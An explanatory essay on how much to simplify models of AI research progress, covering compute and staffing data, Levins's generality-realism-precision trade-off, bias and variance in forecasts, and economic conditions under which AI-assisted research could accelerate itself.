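# How much to simplify when modelling AI research: tractability against fidelity

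## What a model of AI research describes and what it is for

Forecasters, economists and policy analysts build models of AI research to estimate how fast AI will advance and to compare plans for dealing with it. A model here is a simplified description of a system, in equations, code or rules, that people use to reason about the system. AI research is hard to describe this way because a few companies do most of the costliest work, they keep much of it secret, and the parts of the research feed back into one another. So every modeller leaves some things out and distorts others. These simplifications make a model easier to solve, fit to data, understand and use, but they can also remove something that would have changed the answer.

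### The system

According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the organisations with the most computing power (compute) are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The analysis tentatively estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with compute equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common unit, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. The five companies together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows compute spending growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Although the companies compete, Anthropic has agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI.

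A developer needs compute for experiments, for the final training run that produces a finished system, and for inference, which means running finished systems for customers or its own staff. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went on the final runs behind released models. At two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the share was about 12 and 23 per cent respectively. The error bars are wide, but all three companies spent most of the money on experiments and other preparation.

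Researchers and engineers design those experiments to produce better algorithms, which reach the same performance with less compute. They also need training data. Revenue pays for part of this work. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, and reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for the year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that outside investors still supply much of what developers spend. Governments can constrain all of this, for instance through safety rules or limits on chip exports. Cunningham and colleagues think that politics and regulation could slow AI deployment substantially even where the technical conditions for rapid progress hold.

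### Parameters, structure and inputs

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. Applied to AI it reads:

new algorithmic progress per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the quantity of research labour and A is the algorithmic efficiency that the field has already reached. The exponents λ and β are *parameters*, numbers the modeller must supply. The formula assumes that progress depends only on labour and past efficiency. This is a *structural assumption*, a choice about which parts a model has and how they connect. L is an *exogenous input*, a quantity set outside the model that nothing inside it can change. If revenue tripled, real companies might hire more researchers, but L in the equation would stay the same. The formula is a *production function*, since it turns inputs into an output. L is also an *aggregation*,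 because it replaces thousands of different people with one quantity.

The exponent λ is also an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If λ is 0.5, one per cent more researchers raise annual progress by about half a per cent, and twice as many raise it by 41 per cent, since 2^0.5 is 1.41. Jones's formula keeps the elasticity constant, but in a laboratory it might well fall, for example when new staff have to queue for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues allow for that.

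*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. If a developer triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, its effective compute grows ninefold. Efficiency gains can be very large. On one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

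These quantities describe what goes into AI systems. To describe what the systems can do, many modellers use the *time horizon*, a measure that the evaluation group METR developed. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A system with a time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may spend only minutes on each.

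### When are all researchers interchangeable?

A model that uses a single variable, L, for all researchers assumes that they are interchangeable. This assumption is false, though it may be harmless. When Epoch AI reviewed the developers' job postings, it found 21 openings at OpenAI related to designing its own chips and none at Anthropic. Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025, which it would have had little reason to do if any researcher could fill those jobs.

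Take an invented laboratory with 200 engineers, who build and run experiments, and 100 scientists, who decide which experiments are worth running. Suppose its true research capacity is

capacity = engineers^(2/3) × scientists^(1/3)

If the laboratory doubles both groups, capacity doubles, and a model based only on headcount is correct. If it instead hires 300 engineers and no scientists, headcount still doubles, from 300 to 600, but capacity rises by a factor of 1.84. The headcount model's estimate is then about 9 per cent too high, a small error compared with the other uncertainties in this field.

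The headcount model is useless, however, for deciding whom the laboratory should hire next. In the lopsided laboratory, one more scientist adds two and a half times as much capacity as one more engineer. In the headcount model, both add the same amount, and no amount of data on total staff could correct that, because the equation does not include the difference between them.

The error in the total is small only if engineers can partly replace scientists. If each scientist could keep only two engineers busy, the 300 new engineers would add nothing, and counting heads would also get the total badly wrong. So the assumption is safe when the mix of skills stays roughly constant or when one skill can replace another. Cunningham and colleagues use a single L, but they ask developers to publish staff numbers by seniority and role so that later models won't have to.

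### Tractability and fidelity

*Tractability* is how easily people can solve a model, estimate it from data, understand it and use it. A model can be easy in one of these ways and very hard in another, though modellers tend to speak of tractability as one property.

A detailed model is often harder to estimate than to solve. A computer solves the two-skill model of a laboratory as quickly as the one-skill version, but outsiders lack the staff data to estimate it. Even the total staff counts are uncertain. Epoch AI warns that its count for OpenAI includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may not appear in Google's AI figures. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference. They also wrote down a richer model, in which AI raises economic output and output funds more chips and data, but it requires five more elasticities. They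 fitted a simpler model to the data, mainly for simplicity and because they expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly.

A model is easy to understand if a person can trace a change in its output back to the assumption that caused it. A simulation with dozens of parameters may run in a second and still produce a result its builder can't explain. A model is easy to use if someone with a decision to make can supply the inputs and read the output, which is difficult when categories that seem clear turn out to be hard to define. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) gives the example of "leading lab". A fixed list of names would miss a newcomer, so Sempere and fellow forecasters counted any laboratory that had, within the past two years, carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest to date. That definition works only as long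 as somebody keeps good records of the largest runs. Computing power per dollar can also be hard to define. If a start-up raises a billion dollars from its chip supplier and spends it on that supplier's chips, it is unclear what price it paid.

*Fidelity* is how closely a model's parts and behaviour match those of the system in the respects that matter for the model's purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel. The wooden car matches the real car's shape but not its material, which is good enough for studying aerodynamics.

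Matching a system's parts is different from matching its behaviour. In *Validating Idealized Models*, the philosopher Weisberg distinguishes a system's attributes, such as a pattern it displays, from the mechanisms that produce them. He compares two models of the beech forests that once covered central Europe, both of which reproduce the patchwork of old and young trees that ecologists observe. The simpler model is a flat grid in which each square passes through four stages of growth and a falling beech exposes its northern neighbour to fatal sunlight. The other model adds tree height, crown width and storms. In it, storm damage causes neighbouring patches of forest to develop in step. No one could have learned this from the simpler model, which has no storms.

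The same distinction applies to models of AI research. A line fitted to past time horizons may closely match the behaviour of AI progress without representing researchers, chips or money. A model that includes all three may have the right structure and still miss the trend by years because one parameter is wrong.

### Leaving out and falsifying

Modellers simplify either by omitting a factor or by deliberately describing it falsely. Philosophers call the deliberate falsehoods Galilean idealizations, after Galileo, who often reasoned about simplified cases such as motion without friction. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, omission is less objectionable because a description that leaves something out can still be true of what it includes. Weisberg argues similarly that the flat grid does not get the height of trees wrong, since it was never meant to represent height.

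Other philosophers think that neglecting a relevant cause can also be a falsehood, and for forecasting they seem to have the better argument. A model of AI research with no term for regulation contains no false statement about regulation, but anyone who uses it to forecast 2030 assumes that regulation will keep affecting progress as it did in the years the data cover. Similarly, a report of the total number of researchers only leaves out their skills, whereas a forecast in which any doubling of that number has the same effect treats the researchers as identical.

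*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a view on which a distortion is harmless if replacing it with the correct assumption would hardly change the model's predictions. This standard is usable, but one has to specify which predictions. In the invented laboratory, the same replacement changed the total by 9 per cent and completely changed the answer about hiring.

### Four purposes

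People want at least four things from models of AI research, and they need different kinds of fidelity for each.

Some people want a model to *predict a date*, such as the year in which AI systems will be able to do all of a developer's programming. For this purpose, the model's overall behaviour matters most, and its parts matter only to the extent that they keep the forecast accurate when conditions change. Treating researchers as interchangeable seems harmless here as long as the mix of skills stays the same, but AI may change that mix. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI systems help with some parts of research and not others because they lack what researchers call taste, a sense of which experiments are worth running. Skilled humans would then become the bottleneck, and a model with only one kind of labour would predict a date that is too early.

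To *explain a mechanism*, a modeller needs to include the main cause and is better off leaving out most other things. For example, Cunningham and colleagues study whether AI progress could become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it keeps speeding up even if labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant. They use a series of models, adding a few arrows at a time so that a reader can see what each addition does. The chemists Roald Hoffmann, Vladimir Minkin and Barry Carpenter, whom Weisberg quotes, hold that simple models help people understand even when they predict poorly, and that simplicity may not matter when prediction is the overriding need. The biologist Richard Levins went further and argued that precision, generality and realism trade off against one another.

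*Comparing policies* requires only the difference between one plan and another. An error that shifts the forecast for every plan by the same amount cancels out, so a model can be wrong about dates and still rank the options correctly. But it must include whatever the policy changes. A model with a single labour variable L can't help a government choose between visas for chip designers and visas for machine-learning researchers. Sempere complains that AI forecasts seldom connect to decisions, and cites a forecasting tournament whose opening questions included how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030.

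The remaining purpose is to show others one's reasoning. A published model lets a critic find the exact number or arrow in dispute, and some, such as the AI Futures Model, let readers enter their own values. Its builders, like many forecasters, adjust the model's output for what the model leaves out and give the result as their all-things-considered forecast. For this purpose, even a crude assumption about researchers does little harm if it is clearly stated, though readers may mistake an illustration for a prediction.

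The same assumption about staff, in the same equation, can therefore work well for one reader's purpose but seriously mislead another reader. Modellers also merge rival developers into one, hold regulation fixed, and replace the whole field with a single trend line. Which of these simplifications change the answer, and for which purpose?

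## Why added detail can help or harm a model

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, gave the classic argument against trying to avoid harmful simplifications by putting every known factor into a model. Philosophers have disputed its strength ever since. Statisticians have a separate argument, which can be used to work out whether an extra factor will improve a forecast or make it worse.

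### A model with everything in it

When Levins wrote, geneticists and ecologists were simplifying the same populations in different ways. Geneticists tracked how common each gene variant was and ignored the animals' ages and numbers, while ecologists tracked ages and numbers and ignored evolution. Evidence was growing that populations can evolve about as fast as their numbers change, so a full account needed both. Levins guessed that a faithful model might take a hundred simultaneous differential equations and hundreds of parameters.

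He thought such a model would be useless, for three reasons. First, it had too many parameters for biologists to measure. Some were only vaguely defined, and many would take a lifetime each to measure. Second, nobody could solve the equations on paper, and even good computers could not handle them. Third, even if somebody did solve them, the solution would be a complicated expression of sums, products and quotients that meant nothing to a human reader.

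Better computers have made solving the equations a much smaller problem than it was in 1966, but measurement and understanding are still as difficult for AI research as they were for ecology.

Biologists had to simplify, and Levins held that whether a simplification is legitimate depends partly on the question. The founders of population genetics knew that environments vary, but they assumed a constant one because they wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change at all. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, the result lies somewhere between the results for those two constant values, so modelling the variation would only have complicated the answer. Later biologists asked whether a varying environment can itself reduce genetic diversity, so they could not assume a constant one.

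If a developer's computing power grows between threefold and fourfold a year, in three years it will be between 27 and 64 times today's level. A forecaster who wants only a rough figure can treat the growth rate as constant, but one who wants to know the effect of a bad year for investment needs a model in which the rate can change.

### Three things to give up

Levins wanted models to apply to many systems (generality), resemble those systems (realism), and give exact predictions (precision). He thought no model could maximize all three at once, and he described how different groups of biologists dealt with this limit.

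Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They kept only the parameters that govern one species' short-term behaviour, measured them fairly accurately and computed exact predictions for that case. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They liked general equations, such as Volterra's for predators and prey, that leave out time lags and the effect of crowding on a species' own growth. They hoped the errors would mostly cancel, and that any mismatch with nature would show which complication to add next. Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision. They assumed only that a curve rises or falls, or that it bends upward or downward, so their predictions were comparisons, for example between tropical and temperate species.

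AI forecasters make similar choices. A spreadsheet of one company's chip purchases gives up generality. Jones's equation applies to any kind of research and yields exact numbers, but it gives up realism because it includes almost nothing about how a laboratory works. An economist could instead give up precision and assume only that each further one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency takes more work than the last. Whatever the exact formula, a research staff of constant size would then raise efficiency by a smaller percentage each year. This result gives no dates, but it helps answer whether progress could continue at the same rate without more hiring.

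Levins also merged many causes into one quantity. In his models, a changeable climate, a patchy habitat and scarce food all affect a species by making its environment more uncertain. This keeps the models manageable, but nobody can infer the cause from the uncertainty. Effective compute has the same drawback. If it rises ninefold, nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the developer bought chips or improved its algorithms.

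Sometimes a missing term reverses a conclusion. The standard equation for a population with limited resources is

growth per year = r × x × (K − x) / K

where x is the size of the population, r is how fast it can breed and K is the number that the environment can support. Biologists had derived from this equation that species which breed faster have smaller populations on average. Levins pointed out that the result can flip if something outside the model, such as a predator, removes a constant share p of the population. The population then settles at K × (1 − p/r). With K at 1,000 and p at 0.1, a species with an r of 0.2 settles at 500 and one with an r of 0.5 settles at 800, so the faster breeder is now the more numerous. No amount of care in measuring r and K would have revealed this.

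### Is the conflict necessary?

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that generality, realism and precision need not conflict. By their definitions, which the philosopher Collin Rice sets out in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* (2025), one model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more of the independent variables known to have an effect. A model is precise if it yields point predictions. On these definitions, a modeller can increase all three together whenever the simpler model is a special case of the fuller one.

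Their example compares two equations for the growth of a population of size N:

growth = rN

growth = rN + αN²

The added term represents crowding, a cause that the shorter equation leaves out. The longer equation covers every population that the shorter one does, because α can be zero, and it also covers crowded populations. Once a biologist has put in the numbers, its predictions are just as exact as the shorter one's.

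In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that he had said only that nobody can maximise all three properties at once. One can improve a bad model in every respect, but as models get better, the room for such improvements shrinks, until any gain in one respect means a loss in another. He also asked why anyone would ever stop adding terms if extra terms always helped.

He also argued that a biologist can't treat zero as just another value of α. Anyone who includes crowding in a model has to look for it, think about it and perhaps control it in an experiment, and the best estimate of α will almost never be exactly zero. Even a tiny negative value changes the model's behaviour. With r at 0.02, the population grows for ever if α is zero, but levels off at 2,000 if α is −0.00001. The exponent β in Jones's equation is similar. If β is zero, a constant research staff raises algorithmic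 efficiency by the same percentage every year, but if β is even slightly above zero, the percentage keeps falling. Fitting β always produces an estimate, so a forecaster has to ask whether the data could have distinguished that estimate from zero.

Levins thought Orzack and Sober defined realism too narrowly, because adding an independent variable is only one way to make a model more realistic. He described several others, which have different drawbacks.

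| Change to the model | Levins's example | Counterpart in AI research | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add variables that affect one another | Predators and food species | Revenue and investment | More realistic; may be more or less general and precise |
| Link variables already in the model | Plants attract the predators of the animals that eat them | Revenue pays for more researchers | More realistic, less general; may be more or less precise |
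| Relax a simplifying assumption | Selection varies instead of staying constant | The elasticity of research labour varies | More realistic and general, less precise |
| Narrow the range of application | Exponential growth, only for bacteria in their phase of fast growth | A trend, only for programming tasks | More realistic and precise, less general |

Adding detail usually makes a model more realistic, but not always. Levins gives the example of a model in which plant growth depends on "nutrients", which is vague but true. Replacing that variable with zinc and magnesium makes the model more specific but less realistic, because it now implies that nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium don't matter. Similarly, if a modeller of AI research replaces a single variable for all research inputs with only chips and salaries, the model implies that training data has no effect.

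The factors that modellers add last also tend to be the hardest to measure, since people start with what they know best. One of Levins's examples is how medical bureaucracies respond to an epidemic. How governments would react to an AI accident would be at least as hard to quantify. Levins added that complicated models are often more sensitive to their parameters, so predictions can get worse even if every new parameter is as accurate as the old ones. He thought this was why the very large models of epidemics and the world economy had not predicted noticeably better than simple ones. He gave no figures for that claim, and some complex models have done well since. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, mention climate forecasting and protein structure prediction.

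Odenbaugh (2003), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, defended Levins by arguing that Orzack and Sober had answered a different claim. They were writing about the formal properties of models, and Levins was writing about what people with limited abilities can do with complicated systems. This seems right, but it makes Levins's thesis weaker than it first appears, because practical limits can change. If AI developers published staff numbers by role, a model with several kinds of researcher could become both more realistic and more precise, which would be impossible if the trade-off were a logical one. A modeller therefore can't use the thesis to decide in advance how much detail is too much.

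The philosophers John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg distinguish degrees of conflict between a model's properties, and Rice relies on their distinction. In a strict trade-off, any gain in one property means a loss in another. In simple attenuation, which is weaker, a gain in one property only makes the other harder to achieve. Levins's reply describes a third relationship, in which both properties can improve for a while but can't both reach their maximum. A modeller can overcome attenuation with more work or better data, but in a strict trade-off has to choose which property to favour.

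### Limits that come from the data

Rice thinks most philosophers who wrote about Levins focused on how well models represent the world and neglected the practical limits he began with, such as scarce measurements. Scientists want to check a model's parameters against experiments they can do, and they want the model to apply widely. Rice argues that each aim tends to make the other harder, because experiments are done in particular systems, usually on a small scale. For example, ecologists want to understand changes that take decades and cover large areas, but a ten-year study is long by the standards of their field.

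Rice's example of a thoroughly testable model comes from Kenneth Wilson's 1994 work on a beetle that lays its eggs on seeds. Larvae on the same seed compete for food, and there were several rival models of how many eggs a female should lay. Wilson ran eight experiments, which measured, among other things, how competition affected the weight of emerging adults and how weight affected a female's fertility. He could then compare the models with real data, but only for one population of one species. At the other extreme, Ronald Fisher's theory of natural selection applies to any population, but it needs a growth rate for every genotype, and Fisher admitted that there would often be more genotypes than organisms.

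Scientists occasionally find quantities that both apply widely and can be measured. Physicists, for example, have found properties of materials, at a scale between single atoms and whole objects, that are stable enough to measure and hardly depend on the finer details, so one model fits many materials. The time horizon is perhaps the closest equivalent in AI research, because evaluators can measure it for systems of very different designs. The exponents λ and β are more like Fisher's growth rates, in that they apply to every kind of research but nobody can measure them directly in an experiment.

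Three case studies can't show how common this conflict is, and Rice claims only that it affects much of modelling. Rice also observes that when two variables would represent a system equally well, scientists often choose the one they have data for. This is sensible, but in models of AI research it favours chips and headcount over factors such as research taste. Someone who finds chips in every model may conclude that chips matter most, when modellers may have included them only because they are the easiest thing to count.

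### The statistical cost of an extra factor

None of this gives a modeller a rule for deciding whether to include a particular factor. For forecasts, statistics provides one:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

The error is the gap between the forecast and what happens, and squaring it gives large misses more weight. Bias is the systematic part of the error, which would remain even if the modeller repeated the exercise many times with fresh data. Variance measures how much the forecasts would differ between those repetitions, because each dataset has its own chance patterns. Noise is randomness in the outcome itself, which no model can remove. In the traditional account that Dubova and colleagues describe, extra parameters reduce bias but increase variance, because the model starts to fit the chance patterns in the data.

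Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the natural logarithm of a developer's effective compute in 2030, and that AI systems' help with chip design will add 0.3 to it, which means about 35 per cent more effective compute. Leaving this factor out makes the forecast 0.3 too low on average, which adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the expected squared error. Including an unbiased estimate of the effect with a standard error of 0.5 removes the bias but adds a variance of 0.5², or 0.25, so the forecast is worse even though the model is more realistic. With better data and a standard error of 0.2, the variance would be only 0.04, and including the factor would improve the forecast. The two choices are equally good when the standard error is 0.3, the same size as the effect.

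With the poor data, the forecaster could instead add only a quarter of the estimated effect. The squared bias is then about 0.051 and the variance about 0.016, for a total of roughly 0.066, which is better than either leaving the factor out or including it in full. Statisticians use many methods of this kind, which they call regularization. But the best fraction depends on the true size of the effect, which the forecaster doesn't know and has to judge from other evidence.

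The result can also change when a model leaves out many factors. Suppose there are ten, each with a true effect of 0.3 in one direction or the other, and each with an independent estimate whose standard error is 0.5. Including all ten adds 2.5 to the expected squared error. If five of them speed up progress and five slow it down, leaving them all out adds no error, because the omissions cancel, as the physicists in Levins's account hoped they would. If all ten slow it down, the omissions create a bias of 3, which adds 9 to the squared error. It would then be much better to include them all, even though a single factor considered alone adds less error when left out (0.09) than when included (0.25). Models of AI research face this risk because shortages of electricity, shortages of training data and strict regulation would all slow progress.

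### A good forecast with the wrong uncertainty

The rule applies to a single best guess, but most people who use forecasts of AI also need to know how wrong that guess could be. Leaving out a factor may improve the best guess and still make the forecaster badly overconfident. In the earlier case, one factor has an effect of 0.3. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, a forecaster who leaves the factor out and considers only noise will state a 90 per cent range of 0.33 on either side of the forecast. That range is centred 0.3 too low, so it will contain the true outcome only about 56 per cent of the time.

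The forecaster can correct for this by leaving the factor out of the best guess but widening the range. If the forecaster allows for an unknown error with a standard deviation of 0.3 in addition to the noise, the 90 per cent range grows to 0.59 on either side and contains the outcome about 93 per cent of the time. Levins noted that general models omit factors that have large effects only in rare cases. Such factors barely change a best guess, but they may be the main concern of somebody preparing for a disaster.

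A model can also forecast accurately while being wrong about causes. Dubova and colleagues cite a demonstration with LEGO sets, in which the relationship between the price and the minimum age on the box is positive, negative or absent, depending on whether the model includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. In AI research, staff and computing power have grown together, so a model that includes only staff will attribute some of computing power's contribution to staff. It may forecast well while both keep growing together, but it would badly underestimate the effect of a policy that restricted chips and left hiring alone.

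### Do more parameters always mean more variance?

The traditional account of bias and variance is incomplete. Dubova and colleagues illustrate this with four curves fitted to data from a cubic equation. A straight line is too simple to follow the bends in the data, so it fits badly. A cubic curve predicts well. A curve of degree 20 follows the random noise in the data and predicts badly, but a curve of degree 1,000 predicts well. Researchers call this pattern double descent, because the error falls, rises, then falls again as the number of parameters grows. This seems to happen because common fitting methods tend to find a smooth curve when a great many curves fit the data.

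Double descent does not justify adding parameters to a model of AI research. It depends on how a computer fits the parameters to data, whereas forecasters often choose theirs by judgement, and no fitting method smooths out those guesses. Dubova and colleagues also say it remains unclear how well models that show double descent work in entirely new settings, and long-range forecasts of AI concern such a setting.

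Still, the finding shows that the number of parameters is a poor measure of the risk. Dubova and colleagues mention that a nonlinear formula with one parameter can produce almost any pattern, even the outline of an elephant, while quantum electrodynamics has many components and makes extremely precise predictions. So a modeller could add ten well-measured facts about data centres with little increase in variance, but a single exponent that is uncertain by more than a factor of two could ruin the forecast.

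### Simple and complex methods in practice

In 2015 the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reviewed published comparisons of simple and complex methods. They counted a method as simple if the people using its forecasts could easily understand it, and they concluded that complexity generally makes forecasts less accurate. Dubova and colleagues similarly report little evidence that complex models predict reoffending or the outcomes of fragile families better than a few important variables do.

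The M competitions, started by the forecaster Spyros Makridakis, test forecasting methods on data series whose later values the organisers hold back. Simple methods did well in the early competitions, but more recent results are mixed. The winner of M4, the fourth competition, combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, an old and simple technique that gives recent values more weight. Entries that used only machine learning did poorly. In M5, where the task was to predict sales at Walmart stores, machine-learning methods took the top places.

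The Walmart data suited complex methods unusually well because they contained thousands of related series. The sales of one product in one shop are very noisy, but a holiday affects many products in many shops, so a method that learns from all of them can estimate its effect well. In the earlier example, this would be like reducing the standard error from 0.5 to 0.2 without waiting for more years of data. Shopping habits are also fairly stable, so what a method learns from one year is mostly still true in the next. A complex method lacks the first advantage when it has only a single short series, and the second after a sudden change.

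The data on AI research are much more limited than the Walmart data. Detailed records cover only a few companies and a few years. Test scores are plentiful, but they come from a limited number of systems, and one improvement in training can raise a system's scores on many tests at once, so hundreds of scores may contain far less information than hundreds of independent observations. Computing power is also growing so fast that forecasting even a few years ahead means extrapolating well beyond the data. Dubova and colleagues describe psychologists who fitted a complex model to moral decisions and then used it to improve simpler theories, but those psychologists had about 40 million decisions. Nobody has a comparable dataset on how AI laboratories turn money and staff into progress.

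This is a good reason to prefer simple models, but a factor that is barely detectable in past data may be about to become important. Suppose that AI systems' contribution to AI research adds 0.02 to the logarithm of annual progress today, and that this effect doubles every year. Leaving it out now adds 0.0004 to the expected squared error, which is far too little to notice in the historical record. In five years the effect will be 0.64, and leaving it out will add 0.41, more than the 0.25 added by including it with a standard error of 0.5. A forecaster who waits for the data to justify including the factor will wait too long, so the decision has to be based on an understanding of how the research is done.

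## Reducing AI research to a few inputs and outputs

Economists who model AI research reduce it to a few quantities and ask whether progress can drive further progress. Cunningham and colleagues start with Jones's equation and add to it step by step.

### From Jones's equation to a feedback loop

Jones's equation for annual algorithmic progress is L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers and A is existing algorithmic efficiency. The exponent 1−β is the elasticity of progress with respect to existing efficiency. Growth speeds up even with a fixed number of researchers if this exponent is above 1, but slows if it is below 1 unless the number of researchers keeps increasing.

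Suppose this elasticity is 0.4. Once algorithms are twice as efficient, the same staff adds 2^0.4, or 1.32, times as much efficiency each year. Because the level has doubled, the percentage growth rate falls by about a third. If λ is 0.5, the developer needs 2.3 times as many researchers to keep the growth rate constant. Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find values too low for self-sustaining acceleration, unless something else feeds back into the research.

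In the next model, AI systems do. Their capabilities depend on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and they help researchers find better algorithms. This takes two more elasticities: capabilities to algorithms (how much better the systems get when algorithms improve) and progress to capabilities (how much faster research goes when the systems improve). The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and separate loops add up, so the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration becomes

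progress to its own level + (progress to capabilities × capabilities to algorithms) > 1

With invented values of 0.5 for progress to capabilities and 0.8 for capabilities to algorithms, the sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the growth rate falls by 13 per cent instead of a third. AI systems are helping to improve AI in this example, but progress still slows if staff and compute stay constant.

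In this model, even fully automating research doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because improvements may get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would certainly set one off.

### Bottlenecks and lopsided progress

Cunningham and colleagues then add experimental compute, inference compute and data. The condition has the same form as before, because the model holds all three fixed, but the elasticities can now fall as progress continues. Better AI systems may propose more experiments than the developer has chips to run, or they may write excellent code while humans still choose the research direction. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the elasticities will change as well as what they are today.

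The gains from improving only one part of a training process can shrink quickly. Suppose the process has two stages, each of which uses 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises by 82 per cent. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total from 55 to 50.5, a gain of only 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts", in which the condition holds for a while and then fails. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If the code running on a chip already achieves half the chip's maximum speed, its speed can at most double.

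The models so far treat capability as one quantity, so they can't represent some capabilities accelerating while others slow down. A further version separates narrow capabilities, which help with improving algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities enter the condition for accelerating algorithmic efficiency. The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate too has an extra term for how fast the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities is itself changing. Suppose the narrow loops sum to 1.1, but each one per cent gain in efficiency weakens that effect by 0.2 per cent. The total for broad capabilities is then 0.9. Algorithms would improve ever faster, and so might benchmark scores in programming and mathematics, while progress in messier work slowed.

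### When revenue buys the chips

In the richest model, AI can raise output, and output can pay for more compute and data. Output can mean a country's economy or one developer's revenue. The model adds five elasticities: that of output to capabilities, those of capabilities to training compute and to data, and those of progress to experimental compute and to inference compute. In the invented example, the elasticity of output to capabilities is 0.3, the two elasticities of capabilities add up to 0.6, and the two elasticities of progress add up to 0.5. In Cunningham and colleagues' extended condition, three terms must together exceed 1.

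| Loop | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms make better AI systems, which find better algorithms | 0.5 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.4) | 0.67 |
| Output pays for training compute and data, which improve AI systems | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Output pays for experimental and inference compute, which speed up research | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.4) | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.05 |

The 0.67 restates the earlier result, since 0.4 + 0.4 is below 1 exactly when 0.4 / 0.6 is below 1. Adding both economic loops takes the total past the threshold, though adding only one would not. This reverses the conclusion even though the original three numbers are unchanged.

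The result reverses partly because the basic model describes progress with a fixed stock of chips, while the extended one describes progress when the stock grows with output. The basic model is probably the better choice for studying a sudden acceleration inside one company over a few months, since data centres take a long time to build, but fixed compute would be a strange assumption over a decade.

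The new conclusion is also fragile, because the total falls just below 1 if the elasticity of output to capabilities is 0.26 instead of 0.3. The evidence on that elasticity is poor, and its value depends on how output is defined. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, which suggests a low value for the whole economy. AI developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, which suggests a much higher value for a single company. The condition also assumes that spending on each kind of compute and on data grows in proportion to output, but much of what developers can spend currently depends on investors' expectations.

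### One number for research effort

To fit a model to data, Cunningham and colleagues set the economic loops aside and combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. They assume that all three interact in the same way with the progress already made, so an AI system and a human contributing equal effort would find the same improvements and leave the same ones for later.

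Some modellers combine human and AI research effort into a single input because there are years of data on human researchers, whereas AI systems have contributed much to research only recently. If AI effort has the same effect as human effort, those data can be used to estimate what additional AI effort would achieve.

They measure growth in research effort by averaging the growth of its inputs, weighted by what developers spend on each. They reason that a developer trying to keep its costs down will shift money between inputs until an extra dollar buys the same progress whichever input it goes to. An input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. If staff account for 40 per cent of research spending, one per cent more staff raises research effort by 0.4 per cent. But developers may misjudge the balance in a field that changes this fast, and then the shares show only what developers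 believe the elasticities to be.

The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration becomes a product of three terms:

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, provided both have been steady.

### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. They use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and they assume that research effort also triples, since staff and chips have both grown at roughly that rate. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many AI tests on one scale. Across past AI systems, each doubling of training compute has come with about 4.5 more points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has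 the same effect.

They have almost no evidence on how much research effort rises with capability, so they calculate how large that effect would have to be. A one per cent gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that rise must increase research effort by at least one per cent, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic system of 2026, scores one point above its predecessor, so to meet this condition it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

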